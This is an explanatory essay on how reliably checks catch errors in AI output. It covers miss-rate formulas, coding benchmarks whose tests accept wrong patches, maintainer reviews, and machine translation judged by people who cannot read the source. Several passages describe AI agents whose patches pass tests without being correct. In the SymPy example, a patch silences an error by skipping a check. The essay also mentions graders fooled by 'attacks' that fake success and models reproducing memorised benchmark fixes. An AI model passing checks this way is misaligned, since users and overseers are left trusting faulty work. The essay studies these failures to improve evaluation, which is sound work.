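A formula gives the risk that a user runs for any miss rate and any share of wrong outputs. Let p be the share of all outputs that are right, m the miss rate, and a the share of right outputs that the check accepts (one minus the false alarm rate). The share 1 − p of outputs is wrong, and m of those get through. The share p is right, and a of those get through. Therefore

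share of accepted outputs that are wrong = (1 − p)m ÷ ((1 − p)m + pa)

Take a check that accepts 95% of right outputs and misses half of the wrong ones. If the model is right 80% of the time, the accepted wrong outputs make up 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 of the total and the accepted right ones 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, so 12% of what the user accepts is wrong. If the model is right only 5% of the time, the same check leaves her with 91% wrong. The table gives the result for other values, always with a = 0.95:

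| Share of outputs that are right | Miss rate 50% | Miss rate 10% | Miss rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 34% | 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 68% | 30% | 4% |
| 5% | 91% | 67% | 17% |

When a model can rarely do a task, most of the outputs that pass a check will be wrong, even if the check catches nine errors out of ten. Someone who learned to trust the check on easy work may not realize this when she moves on to harder work.

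The formula also explains two findings that seem to conflict. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that among programs that passed a basic set of tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. Yet the miss rate tends to rise as models get stronger, a pattern that Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, confirmed on three programming benchmarks. Both can be true because a stronger model's errors can be harder to catch but much rarer. Suppose a weak model is right 20% of the time and 30% of its wrong outputs pass, while a strong one is right 90% of the time and 60% of its wrong outputs pass. With a = 0.95, 56% of the weak model's accepted outputs are wrong, compared with 7% of the strong model's.

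Checking each output several times works for matrices because each random column gives an independent chance to catch the error. AI judges are much less independent. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on the MATH-500 problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. A majority vote can even increase the share of errors among accepted answers. This happens whenever the vote raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones, as it did in his data on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

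### Trying again until something passes

An AI system can produce another attempt almost for free, so users and developers often let it retry until an output passes. If nothing else changes, this cannot improve on the percentages in the table. Iyengar gives the exact chance of ending up with a right output after N independent attempts at a task:

chance of a right output = (share of accepted outputs that are right) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

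Here s is the chance that a single attempt passes, rightly or wrongly. With more attempts the last factor approaches 1, so the chance of success cannot exceed the share of accepted outputs that are right. If the model does a task correctly 5% of the time, with m = 0.5 and a = 0.95, one attempt gives the user a right output about 5% of the time and a wrong one 47.5% of the time. With unlimited retries, these figures rise to 9% and 91%, so retrying mainly turns rejections into accepted errors.

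Real workloads mix easy and hard tasks, and retries fall mostly on the hard ones. Suppose the same check is applied to 100 tasks, and the model gets half of them right 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. After one attempt at each, about 72 outputs pass, and 34% of those are wrong. If the model retries the rest until they all pass, the user gets 28 more outputs, about 22 of them wrong, and the overall share of errors rises to 47%.

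Such a mixture is realistic. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one right answer to 96% of them. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to how the model performs on the tasks that get retried.

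Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction in *Mining or Synthesis?*. They grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker accepted a solution, then had human experts judge a random sample of the accepted solutions. The experts found 28% wrong where the model had needed two attempts, 35% where it had needed three or four, and 49% where it had needed five to eight. A long run of failures suggests that the model can't do the task, so the solution that finally passes deserves less trust. This warning appears only if the check rejects most wrong outputs. If the check accepts half of them, even a task that the model gets right 5% of the time passes after about two attempts on average, and the user has little reason to suspect that the output is wrong.

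The number of attempts worth making depends on how much harm an error does. If a right output does 1 unit of good and a wrong one does C units of harm, accepting outputs is worthwhile only when the share of errors among them is below 1 ÷ (1 + C). That threshold is 20% when an error does four times as much harm as a right output does good. Stroebl and colleagues ran this calculation on 200 attempts at each problem in a programming benchmark, treating the attempts themselves as free. The best number of attempts was often below ten. It could be zero when the model was weak and errors were very harmful, meaning the user would do better not to use the model.

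### Measuring the miss rate

*Veritas* (2026), which presents a system for generating checkers for AI agents' work, concludes that developers must test a checker on outputs whose correctness they already know, because neither reading the checker's code nor looking at its leaderboard score shows how reliable it is. Human checkers need to be tested the same way.

One way to test a checker is to plant errors. The tester takes outputs known to be right, introduces one error into some of them, and gives the checker the whole set without saying which ones were changed. The share of changed outputs the checker accepts is its miss rate for errors of that kind, and the share of unchanged outputs it rejects is its false alarm rate. *Veritas* creates the errors mechanically, by removing one step from a correct solution or changing one value to an adjacent one, such as a booking for 15 March instead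 of 14 March. The checker must also reject an attempt that does nothing.

*VerifierBench* (2026), a test for automatic checkers, uses four groups of outputs:

- the reference solution;
- valid variants, which meet every requirement in a different way;
- ordinary errors, such as half-finished work, near misses and changes that break something that worked before;
- attacks, which exploit a gap in the check or fake a sign of success.

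The testers decide whether each output should pass before they run any checker, so the checker's verdicts can't influence the labels. Including valid variants prevents a checker from getting a perfect score by rejecting everything except the reference solution.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often a checker misses errors. If a checker misses 6 of 20 planted errors, its true miss rate could plausibly be from 12% to 54% (a 95% confidence interval). If it misses 30 of 100, the range narrows to 21% to 40%.

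Planted errors also help to estimate how many real ones remain, which software engineers call error seeding. Suppose a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted errors in a document, along with 35 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, she has found 70% of them, so there were about 50 and about 15 remain. That assumption is the method's weak point, because people plant errors that they can think of, and the most dangerous ones may be those that nobody thought of. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that would help to find them, in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with AI assistance, tries to catch them.

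The other way is to audit real work. An auditor draws a random sample of accepted outputs and checks each one as thoroughly as possible, with the full source, a bilingual expert or whatever the task requires. Such a check may be impractical for every output but can be feasible for a sample. Suppose the auditor finds no errors in 300 outputs. If a share r of all accepted outputs were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 good ones would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰. This falls below 5% once r exceeds about 1%, so she can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than that. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs audited, so a clean audit of 30 rules out only error rates above about 10%. A single error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

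This assumes that the audit catches every error. An audit that catches only half of them doubles the limit, to about 2%. In Rao and colleagues' study, human experts found 28% to 49% of the accepted mathematics solutions wrong. When two AI judges checked the same solutions, the better judge found 12% to 24% wrong, and the other 7% to 13%. A developer who relied on the weaker judge would have seen about a quarter of the errors.

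An audit of accepted outputs measures how many of them are wrong, which is what a user most needs to know. To get the miss rate, the auditor also has to sample the rejected outputs to estimate how many errors the check caught. She then scales both results up to all outputs and divides the missed errors by the total errors.

She should also assess easy and hard tasks separately. Iyengar found that the accuracy of AI judges varied with task difficulty, so a single average for all tasks gave biased forecasts. Rare kinds of task need particular care because a random audit can miss their errors. Suppose one kind makes up 0.5% of accepted outputs and 91% of those are wrong, while everything else is right. A random audit of 300 outputs would still find no errors about one time in four. Anyone who uses the model mainly for that kind of task needs a separate sample of those outputs.

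## Code that passes its tests

Programmers usually decide whether a program works by running its test suite rather than reading every line. The suite compares the program's results with the expected ones for a set of inputs. Once somebody has written it, a computer can run it in seconds or minutes, which makes it one of the easiest ways to check AI work.

Suppose an AI system has to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and it produces this Python code:

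```python
def median(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

To find the median, the function sorts the list and returns the element at half the list's length, rounded down, counting positions from zero. For [9, 1, 4], the sorted list is [1, 4, 9] and half of 3 rounded down is 1, so the function returns the element at position 1, which is 4, the correct median. The function is right for every list of odd length, so it passes any number of tests that use only such lists. But a list of even length has two middle elements, and its median is their average. For [1, 2, 3, 4], the function returns 3 when it should return 2.5.

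Programmers often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of the code's lines that run during the tests. Here a single test runs every line, so coverage is 100% even though the fault remains. A test with an even-length list can still miss the fault. For [1, 2, 2, 3], the function returns 2, which is correct only because the two middle elements are equal.

A function this small is easy to check properly, because anyone who thinks of [1, 2, 3, 4] can add that test in seconds. In a program of 100,000 lines, most of the effort goes into thinking of the cases that need a test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) traces this difficulty to automatic program repair systems that predate language models, and warns that the tests supplied with a program are not equivalent to a specification of what it should do.

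### Wrong patches that pass

Much of the evidence on real software comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that human developers have already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent reads the problem report and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code as it stood before the fix. The hidden tests come largely from the developer who made the original fix. They were good enough to confirm that fix, but nobody designed them to separate all correct patches from all incorrect ones. According to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of the tasks in under an hour each.

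In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 passing patches from three agents. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developer changed along with the fix. When they ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches failed at least one test that the human fix passed. They then had a language model try to write tests on which each patch behaved differently from the human fix, and it succeeded for 29.6% of the patches.

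A patch can differ from the human fix and still be right, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51. They extrapolated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong. If the undecided patches were wrong too, the figure would be about 30%.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. When users created a point with automatic evaluation switched off, the library reported an error about imaginary coordinates even when the coordinates were whole numbers. The developer corrected the way the library recognises imaginary numbers. The agent's patch instead skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. The error disappeared and the benchmark's tests passed, but the library would now also accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

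Other researchers have strengthened the tests and recounted the passes. *UTBoost* (2025) added new tests and corrected the program that reads the test results. It found 169 wrong patches that SWE-bench Verified had counted as passes, and another 176 in a smaller set called SWE-bench Lite. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found many more with a method in two stages:

1. A language model writes new tests from the problem report and the human fix, aiming at relevant lines of code that the tests don't yet run.
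2. A language model writes patches that look plausible but are wrong. Whenever one of them passes, the model writes a further test to catch it.

Yu and colleagues ran the stronger tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 top-ranked agents. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (20%) and exposed at least one wrong patch in 251 of the 500 tasks.

In one task, the agent had to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret", so 25 patches passed even though they would fail if someone entered the password as a number.

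These results also give a rough miss rate for the original tests. The top-ranked agent passed 78.8% of the tasks under the original tests and 62.2% under the stronger ones. If the stronger tests are right, 16.6% of its patches were wrong but passed the original tests. The original tests rejected another 21.2%. If all of those were wrong too, the original tests missed 16.6 out of every 37.8 wrong patches, or 44%. If some of the rejected patches were right, the miss rate was higher.

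Most of the missed errors were substantive. Yu and colleagues sorted 100 of the newly rejected patches by cause and found that 47% contained faulty logic and 35% were incomplete, handling the main case but not the exceptions. *TestJack* (2026) uses a language model to look for gaps in benchmark tests and has it consider similar faults, such as a change made in only one of several places that need it.

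The 20% figure depends on the new tests being fair. The language model built them around one human fix, so a test can easily require a detail of that fix that wasn't in the problem report. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 tasks, found this fault in 53, and corrected it. Excluding those 53 tasks entirely reduces the rejected patches to 1,683, or 15%. Together with the 11% from Wang and colleagues, who studied older agents, this suggests that between a tenth and a fifth of the patches that passed did not work properly.

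### What maintainers would merge

A software project needs more from a patch than working code. The programmers who look after the project, called maintainers, read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the project. METR (2026) studied how often maintainers would merge patches that had passed the benchmark's tests.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models, ranging from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written a patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason.

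Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided every model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjustment assumes maintainers are as likely to turn down a good AI patch as a good human one.

After the adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were on average 24 percentage points lower than scores based on the tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The gap matters for forecasts based on benchmark scores. METR calculated a time horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from the test results, but about 8 minutes from the maintainers' decisions. Both numbers are rough because few of the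 benchmark's tasks are long.

A maintainer could reject a patch for three main reasons:

- **Core functionality:** the patch does not solve the problem, or has bugs.
- **Damage elsewhere:** the patch breaks other code in the project.
- **Code quality:** the patch is long-winded, for example, or ignores the project's conventions.

Strictly speaking, only the first two are errors that the tests missed, since nobody wrote the tests to judge style. A clumsy patch that works is wrong only if the target property is that the project can merge it.

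The reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found more failures of core functionality among its passing patches. More of Claude Opus 4's problems were only about quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models in this respect. The 24-point gap therefore includes many patches that worked but had quality problems, so the studies with stronger tests are a better guide to how much faulty code gets through. The maintainers could also have missed faults, because they had no tests to run and METR had told them that the patches had passed an automatic grader.

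The absence of tests was one of several differences from ordinary work. Projects normally use continuous integration, which automatically runs tests and style checks on every proposed change, but METR could not keep it running on old versions of the code. Each model had only one attempt at a patch, whereas a human developer would usually revise it after a reviewer's comments. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks that better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. However, the maintainers did not require the models to write their own tests, which worked in the models' favor.

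The study also covered only 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, so the average for other projects could be quite different. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was more than a year old by December 2026. METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, which would mean the gap was growing, but this difference was not significant at the 5% level. The difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release. The study is good evidence that test scores overstated how useful the agents of 2024 and 2025 were, but weak evidence about whether the gap has grown or shrunk since then.

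### Tests that reject correct work

Test suites can also reject patches that work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks.

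In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read the type information in Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the developer chose and the task description never mentions. A patch that does the job but uses a different function name fails before any test runs.

In another 18.8%, the tests covered things the description had left out. For example, one developer had fixed three problems with a SymPy function at once. The benchmark describes only one of them to the agent but tests all three, so models often fixed that one and still failed.

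The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, though the other 362 may have faults too. That is still more than the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain estimated in 2025. Epoch AI, the research group that published their estimate, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI's result also bears on the METR study, which assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. METR checked this assumption on 27 tasks, not chosen at random, and found only one where the tests rejected a valid patch. If such rejections are more common than that, the maintainers' scores should be higher and the 24-point gap somewhat smaller. The finding that maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches does not depend on this assumption.

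When tests are too strict, a pass can be a sign that the model has memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new parameter, `edit_only`, that was not in the description. The model's written reasoning included a detail from release notes, that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI also got three leading models to reproduce original fixes or details of the problem descriptions from memory. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro.

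A later audit led it to withdraw that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which two groups then reviewed. Researchers working with AI agents confirmed faults in 200, and software engineers in 249. Some tests were too strict, some task descriptions were misleading or left out requirements, and some tests covered so little that incomplete patches could pass. The engineers considered poor coverage the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the researchers working with AI agents in 4.1%.

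The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score 70% on those alone, so at least 10 points of the top score came from broken tasks, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory.

Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, measured both faults in SWE-Bench Pro's tests and its own. According to a May 2026 VentureBeat report, the company drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations on them three times, and had an AI judge decide whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's. Datacurve had an interest in this result. Also, if the AI judge overlooked an error, it would count a wrong patch as correct, making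 the tests look less lenient than they are.

Other audits differ on which fault is more common, partly because of where the auditors looked. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 faults in the graders of a new benchmark, of which 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted wrong work. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model. They were following up results that surprised them, which is a good way to find tests that are too strict but tends to miss tests that accept wrong patches, because a pass doesn't look surprising.

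*Veritas* fed wrong work to the official graders of six benchmarks. Most of the faults it confirmed were cases where the grader was too lenient, which is the kind of fault this method tends to find. In one benchmark of 146 customer-service tasks, 33 graders accepted a near miss, and in 24 more tasks the database comparison passed an agent that had done nothing. OpenAI's first audit instead started from tasks that a model kept failing, so it was bound to find mostly tests that were too strict. It cannot show how many of the tasks the model solved had tests that were too lenient.

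A weak test can also pass good work, in which case the pass is correct but uninformative. One task in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* required a program to solve equations from physics, but the grader did not confirm that the program had solved them. The three strongest models still wrote genuine solvers, 477 to 1,560 lines long. The researchers learned this by reading the code, and they do not treat the scores as evidence that models can write solvers.

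### Grading on whether a patch is fit to merge

Some benchmarks now try to grade patches as a maintainer would. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released the first version of FrontierCode in June 2026. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The graders still use tests, but they also check the project's build and style rules, limit how much of the code a patch may touch, and have a language model assess its quality. Some criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet for a maintainer to accept it, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero.

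Several of FrontierCode's methods address the faults described above. An agent often has to write tests for its own patch, and these can be worthless. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark whose pass rates depend partly on such tests, audited 1,393 runs and found some tests that would pass whatever the code did. To catch such tests, FrontierCode runs the agent's tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail. It can also use a language model to adapt the tests to the agent's choices, so that a good patch isn't rejected over a function's name. Each task's author also tries to get a deliberately wrong solution past the grader, then checks whether the grader accepts a valid but unusual one.

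In one of the published examples, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a patch with a fault that no test of the program's current behaviour could find. The task was to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For multi-line warnings, the model used the new function for the first line and sent the others straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if somebody later changes where the function sends its warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. The task's author made this fault a blocker, so a patch that has it scores zero.

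Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode's rate of false passes is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. Elsewhere in the announcement, the 81% refers to both false passes and false failures, so it is unclear what they measured. Outsiders would find the figure hard to check because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them. On its page *FrontierCode 1.1*, Epoch AI labels the next version "Not enough info". Cognition also trains its own coding models and ranks them on the benchmark.

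Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, has larger tasks and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, a problem report may describe a bug in one part of the code when a neighbouring part has the same bug, and the agent should fix both. The best model at release, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% and the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 17.7%. Claude Fable 5.2 later scored 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

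Claude Fable 5.2's score is an average, and patches that clear every blocker can still lose points for smaller faults, so at least 49.1% of its patches must have cleared every blocker. Some of the others may work but fail a blocker on design or scope. The result shows that the best models still often fall short of a maintainer's standard on demanding tasks, but it doesn't measure how often their code does the wrong thing.

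During quality control, Cognition's reviewers also frequently found overlooked cases in the original projects' human-written solutions. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution now differs from the project's own change. A benchmark that takes the merged code and its tests as the standard, as SWE-bench does, also misses whatever the developers overlooked.

Security flaws are especially easy to overlook this way. A test normally checks a program on inputs its author expected, while an attacker looks for one that nobody expected. Suppose a function sends users the files they ask for from a public folder. It passes its tests, which cover a file that exists and one that doesn't. But if the function also accepts "../" in a file name, which means "go up one folder", a visitor may be able to download private files from elsewhere on the computer. Ordinary users won't notice anything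 wrong, because the files they ask for still arrive.

During one of Cognition's audits, an AI agent found a security vulnerability in a project's own code for one of the tasks. People reviewed the finding and reported it to the maintainers. One case is weak evidence of how common such flaws are, but it shows that one can remain in a project's code until someone looks specifically for it.

### Rankings and better tests

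People who defend test-based benchmarks can reply that the scores only need to put models in the right order. If weak tests inflate every score by a similar amount, the best model still comes first. Results from June 2026 support this. The Decoder reported scores on SWE-Bench Pro, which uses tests alone, and on FrontierCode. With the figures that Lu and colleagues give for the two lower-ranked models on FrontierCode's 50 hardest tasks, they compare as follows:

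| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | FrontierCode, hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% | 4.7% |

The order is the same, though the scores are far apart. But these four models differ widely in ability, and rankings are less stable when models are close. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives scores on both FrontierCode 1.1 and DeepSWE for seven models. GPT-6 Astra comes first on both and Cognition's older SWE-1.7 comes last, but the order between them changes a good deal. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 is second on FrontierCode and sixth on DeepSWE. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the graders may not be the only reason for the changes.

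Yu and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, because they graded the same patches with both the original tests and stronger ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.82, where 1 would mean an unchanged order. All 30 agents changed rank, and the leader dropped to fifth. Weak tests therefore distinguish strong agents from weak ones fairly reliably, but they are poor for choosing among the leaders.

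A developer can use a benchmark to choose which model to buy, but she cannot use it to work out how many faulty patches her team is merging. Even if the benchmark ranks models perfectly, the chance that a given patch is wrong also depends on how often her own tests miss faults.

More and better tests certainly narrow the gap, though the other reply claims they will close it. Language models have made such tests cheaper to write. Yu and colleagues spent about $5 for each task whose tests they strengthened, compared with $80 for the method in *UTBoost*. Their first batch of new tests exposed wrong patches in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that had never run raised this only to 198, while adding tests designed to catch plausible wrong patches raised it to 251. Running a faulty line doesn't expose the fault unless the input triggers it, as the median function shows.

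But nobody can tell from the errors a test suite catches how many it still misses. On the same 11,041 patches, *UTBoost*'s tests exposed wrong patches in only 10 tasks. Someone who stopped there could have concluded that the original tests were nearly adequate. Harder benchmarks don't necessarily have better tests either. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for a sample of SWE-Bench Pro, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than the 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

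Each added test can also reject correct work, as the 53 overly strict cases showed. For this reason, *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of how researchers judge patches, recommends reporting together how many wrong patches a check catches, how many correct ones it keeps, how many cases remain undecided, and what the checking cost.

The greatest obstacle for ordinary users is that the best methods need a trusted solution to compare with. A programmer who doubted the median function could run it against the one in Python's standard library on thousands of random lists and would quickly find the fault. Wang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues could make a similar comparison because a developer had already fixed each problem. Someone who asks an AI system for new software has no such solution. She can have another model write the tests, but if the request is vague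 about some case, both models may make the same wrong guess, and the code will pass. Tests also can't cover every input, which would require a machine-checked proof.

Better checking then requires someone who knows the project to work out what the request implies, try unusual inputs and read the code. FrontierCode's task authors needed more than 40 hours per task to build graders that automate part of this work. Those graders can be reused for every model that attempts the task, whereas a user's work checking a single patch helps only with that patch.

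## Translations judged by people who cannot read both languages

Only someone who reads both languages can compare a translation with its source text, and most people who use machine translation do so because they cannot read one of the languages.

Researchers judge a translation mainly on fluency, which is whether it is grammatical and natural in its own language, and adequacy, which is whether it preserves the meaning of the source. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) explain in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* that a reader can judge fluency largely from the translation alone. Adequacy depends on both texts, so nobody can establish it without the source.

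For example, the Spanish sentence "Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas" means "I stepped on letters and signs in many languages", but visitors to a museum saw it translated as "Write letters and signs of many languages". The English reads well enough that someone who knows no Spanish could miss the error, whereas they would probably notice that something was wrong with a garbled translation.

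Someone who knows only one of the two languages can judge at most a translation's fluency, and only when the translation is into her own language. If she sends a message in a language she can't read, she can't judge even its fluency, although she knows exactly what the message should say. Most users are in one of these positions. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues) cites an estimate that 99.97% of users are not professional translators, and a survey of 2,520 professionals in British public services, a third of whom had used machine translation at work, mostly in health and social care.

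### What museum visitors noticed

In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 452 visitors at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C. Each visitor helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find something she had lost. In each of four rounds, visitors read a Spanish message about a place, with an English translation, then rated the translation, picked which of two pictures showed the place, and said how confident they were. They then learned whether they had picked the right picture.

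The first and last translations were correct, and the two in the middle were wrong. The researchers randomly assigned each visitor to one of three kinds of error:

- **Fluency errors** spoiled the English but did not point to the wrong picture, as in "I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol", where the last word should be "tree".
- **Harmless adequacy errors** changed the meaning, but not in a way that favoured the wrong picture.
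- **Misleading adequacy errors** changed the meaning and made the wrong picture look right.

The researchers counted the translation "Write letters" as a misleading adequacy error in one case and a harmless one in another. In both cases, the correct picture showed a floor covered in characters. The error was misleading when the alternative picture showed a wall of sticky notes, because people write on sticky notes. It was harmless when the alternative showed a girl looking at a newspaper on a screen. Whether an error matters therefore depends on what the reader does with the translation.

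The results differed by how much Spanish the visitors said they knew:

| Spanish | Visitors | Errors they noticed | Picture choices after misleading errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | None | Less accurate |
| Some | 353 | Fluency errors only | Less accurate |
| High | 36 | All three kinds | No significant change |

The top and bottom rows are based on small samples, since only about 20 visitors without Spanish and about a dozen with good Spanish saw each kind of error. Oddly, the visitors without Spanish missed the fluency errors, although English speakers had spotted them from the English alone when the researchers tested the material. The result for the 353 people with some Spanish is more reliable. They could see the source sentence and still missed both kinds of adequacy error.

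The visitors' confidence did not vary significantly with the kind of error. Visitors who saw misleading errors were more likely to report comparing the Spanish with the English, but this did not help those who knew little Spanish. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people without good Spanish relied on bad translations because they could not assess them and didn't know what else to do, rather than because they trusted them. This conclusion is plausible, but the researchers inferred it. The visitors had to choose a picture in every round and could not ask a Spanish speaker, so the task itself left them little else to do.

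If the conclusion is right, some users find translation hard to check and know that they are guessing. It only seems easy to check to those who take readable English to be accurate English, and there is some evidence that people make this mistake. Carpuat and colleagues report from earlier studies that fluency errors tend to lower trust more than adequacy errors, even though adequacy errors can be more misleading. In the museum, visitors were significantly less willing to use the translator again after fluency errors or misleading errors than after harmless adequacy errors. But the visitors who saw misleading errors picked the wrong picture more often and learned of it straight away, whereas people outside an experiment often never find out that a translation misled them.

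Robertson and Díaz, in *Understanding and Being Understood*, studied 19 conversations that ran through Google Translate. Pairs of participants played roles such as tenant and landlord and had to settle a disagreement. A chat offers an extra check, because a misunderstanding may produce a reply that makes no sense. Yet several participants discovered a misunderstanding only when the researchers interviewed them afterwards and went through the original messages. Such cases were rare and tended to involve translations that were fluent and plausible in context.

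### Translating the translation back

People who send a message in a language they can't read often use backtranslation:

1. A program translates the English message into, say, Spanish.
2. A program, often the same one, translates the Spanish back into English.
3. The sender compares the two English texts and accepts the Spanish if they mean the same.

This lets her compare two English texts instead of comparing English with a language she can't read. But the second English text depends on two translations, and she only wants to know about the first translation.

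Translating a message back into the original language can hide an error. Suppose a program translates "Take the pill once a day" into Spanish but leaves "once" untranslated, producing "Tome la pastilla once al día". In Spanish, "once" means eleven. The translation back into English may still be "Take the pill once a day", either because the program copies the word or because it picks the most likely meaning. The sender then sees a perfect match and doesn't learn that the patient will read "once" as eleven.

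Translating the text back into the original language can also introduce an error. "Había varias pantallas chicas" is a correct translation of "There were several small screens", but "chicas" can also mean "girls". One of the wrong translations in the museum turned the Spanish sentence into "There were several girls in glasses". A sender who got that back would reject the Spanish translation even though it was correct.

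A better program for translating the text back should cause fewer of these false alarms. It may not reduce the misses, because a program that is good at guessing what a faulty sentence was meant to say will correct more errors as it translates back.

Translation researchers have criticised backtranslation since at least 2005. In a 2021 experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, people had to book a hotel room in a language they didn't speak. Backtranslation made them much more confident in their messages but didn't improve the translations.

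*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023), a study of emergency departments, found a use for backtranslation, in which a translation is translated back into the original language. The researchers used Google Translate to put 28 sentences from real discharge instructions, the notes that patients take home, into Chinese. They deliberately included many sentences that were likely to go wrong, and three bilingual physicians judged 13 of the translations inadequate. Then 65 physicians who knew no Chinese decided whether they would give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese. They decided first without help, then again after 35 of them received a backtranslation and the other 30 received a quality estimate, a program's estimate of how much of the meaning had survived.

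Backtranslation was better than the quality estimates at exposing dangerous errors. One sentence told the patient that surgeons had drained her knee, and its translation carried a high clinical risk. Of the physicians with backtranslation, 91% made the right decision about that translation, compared with 37% of those with the quality estimate. For a sentence giving the doses of two antibiotics, the figures were 94% and 53%. The program that produced the quality estimates had rated two of the nine riskiest translations as consistent with the source.

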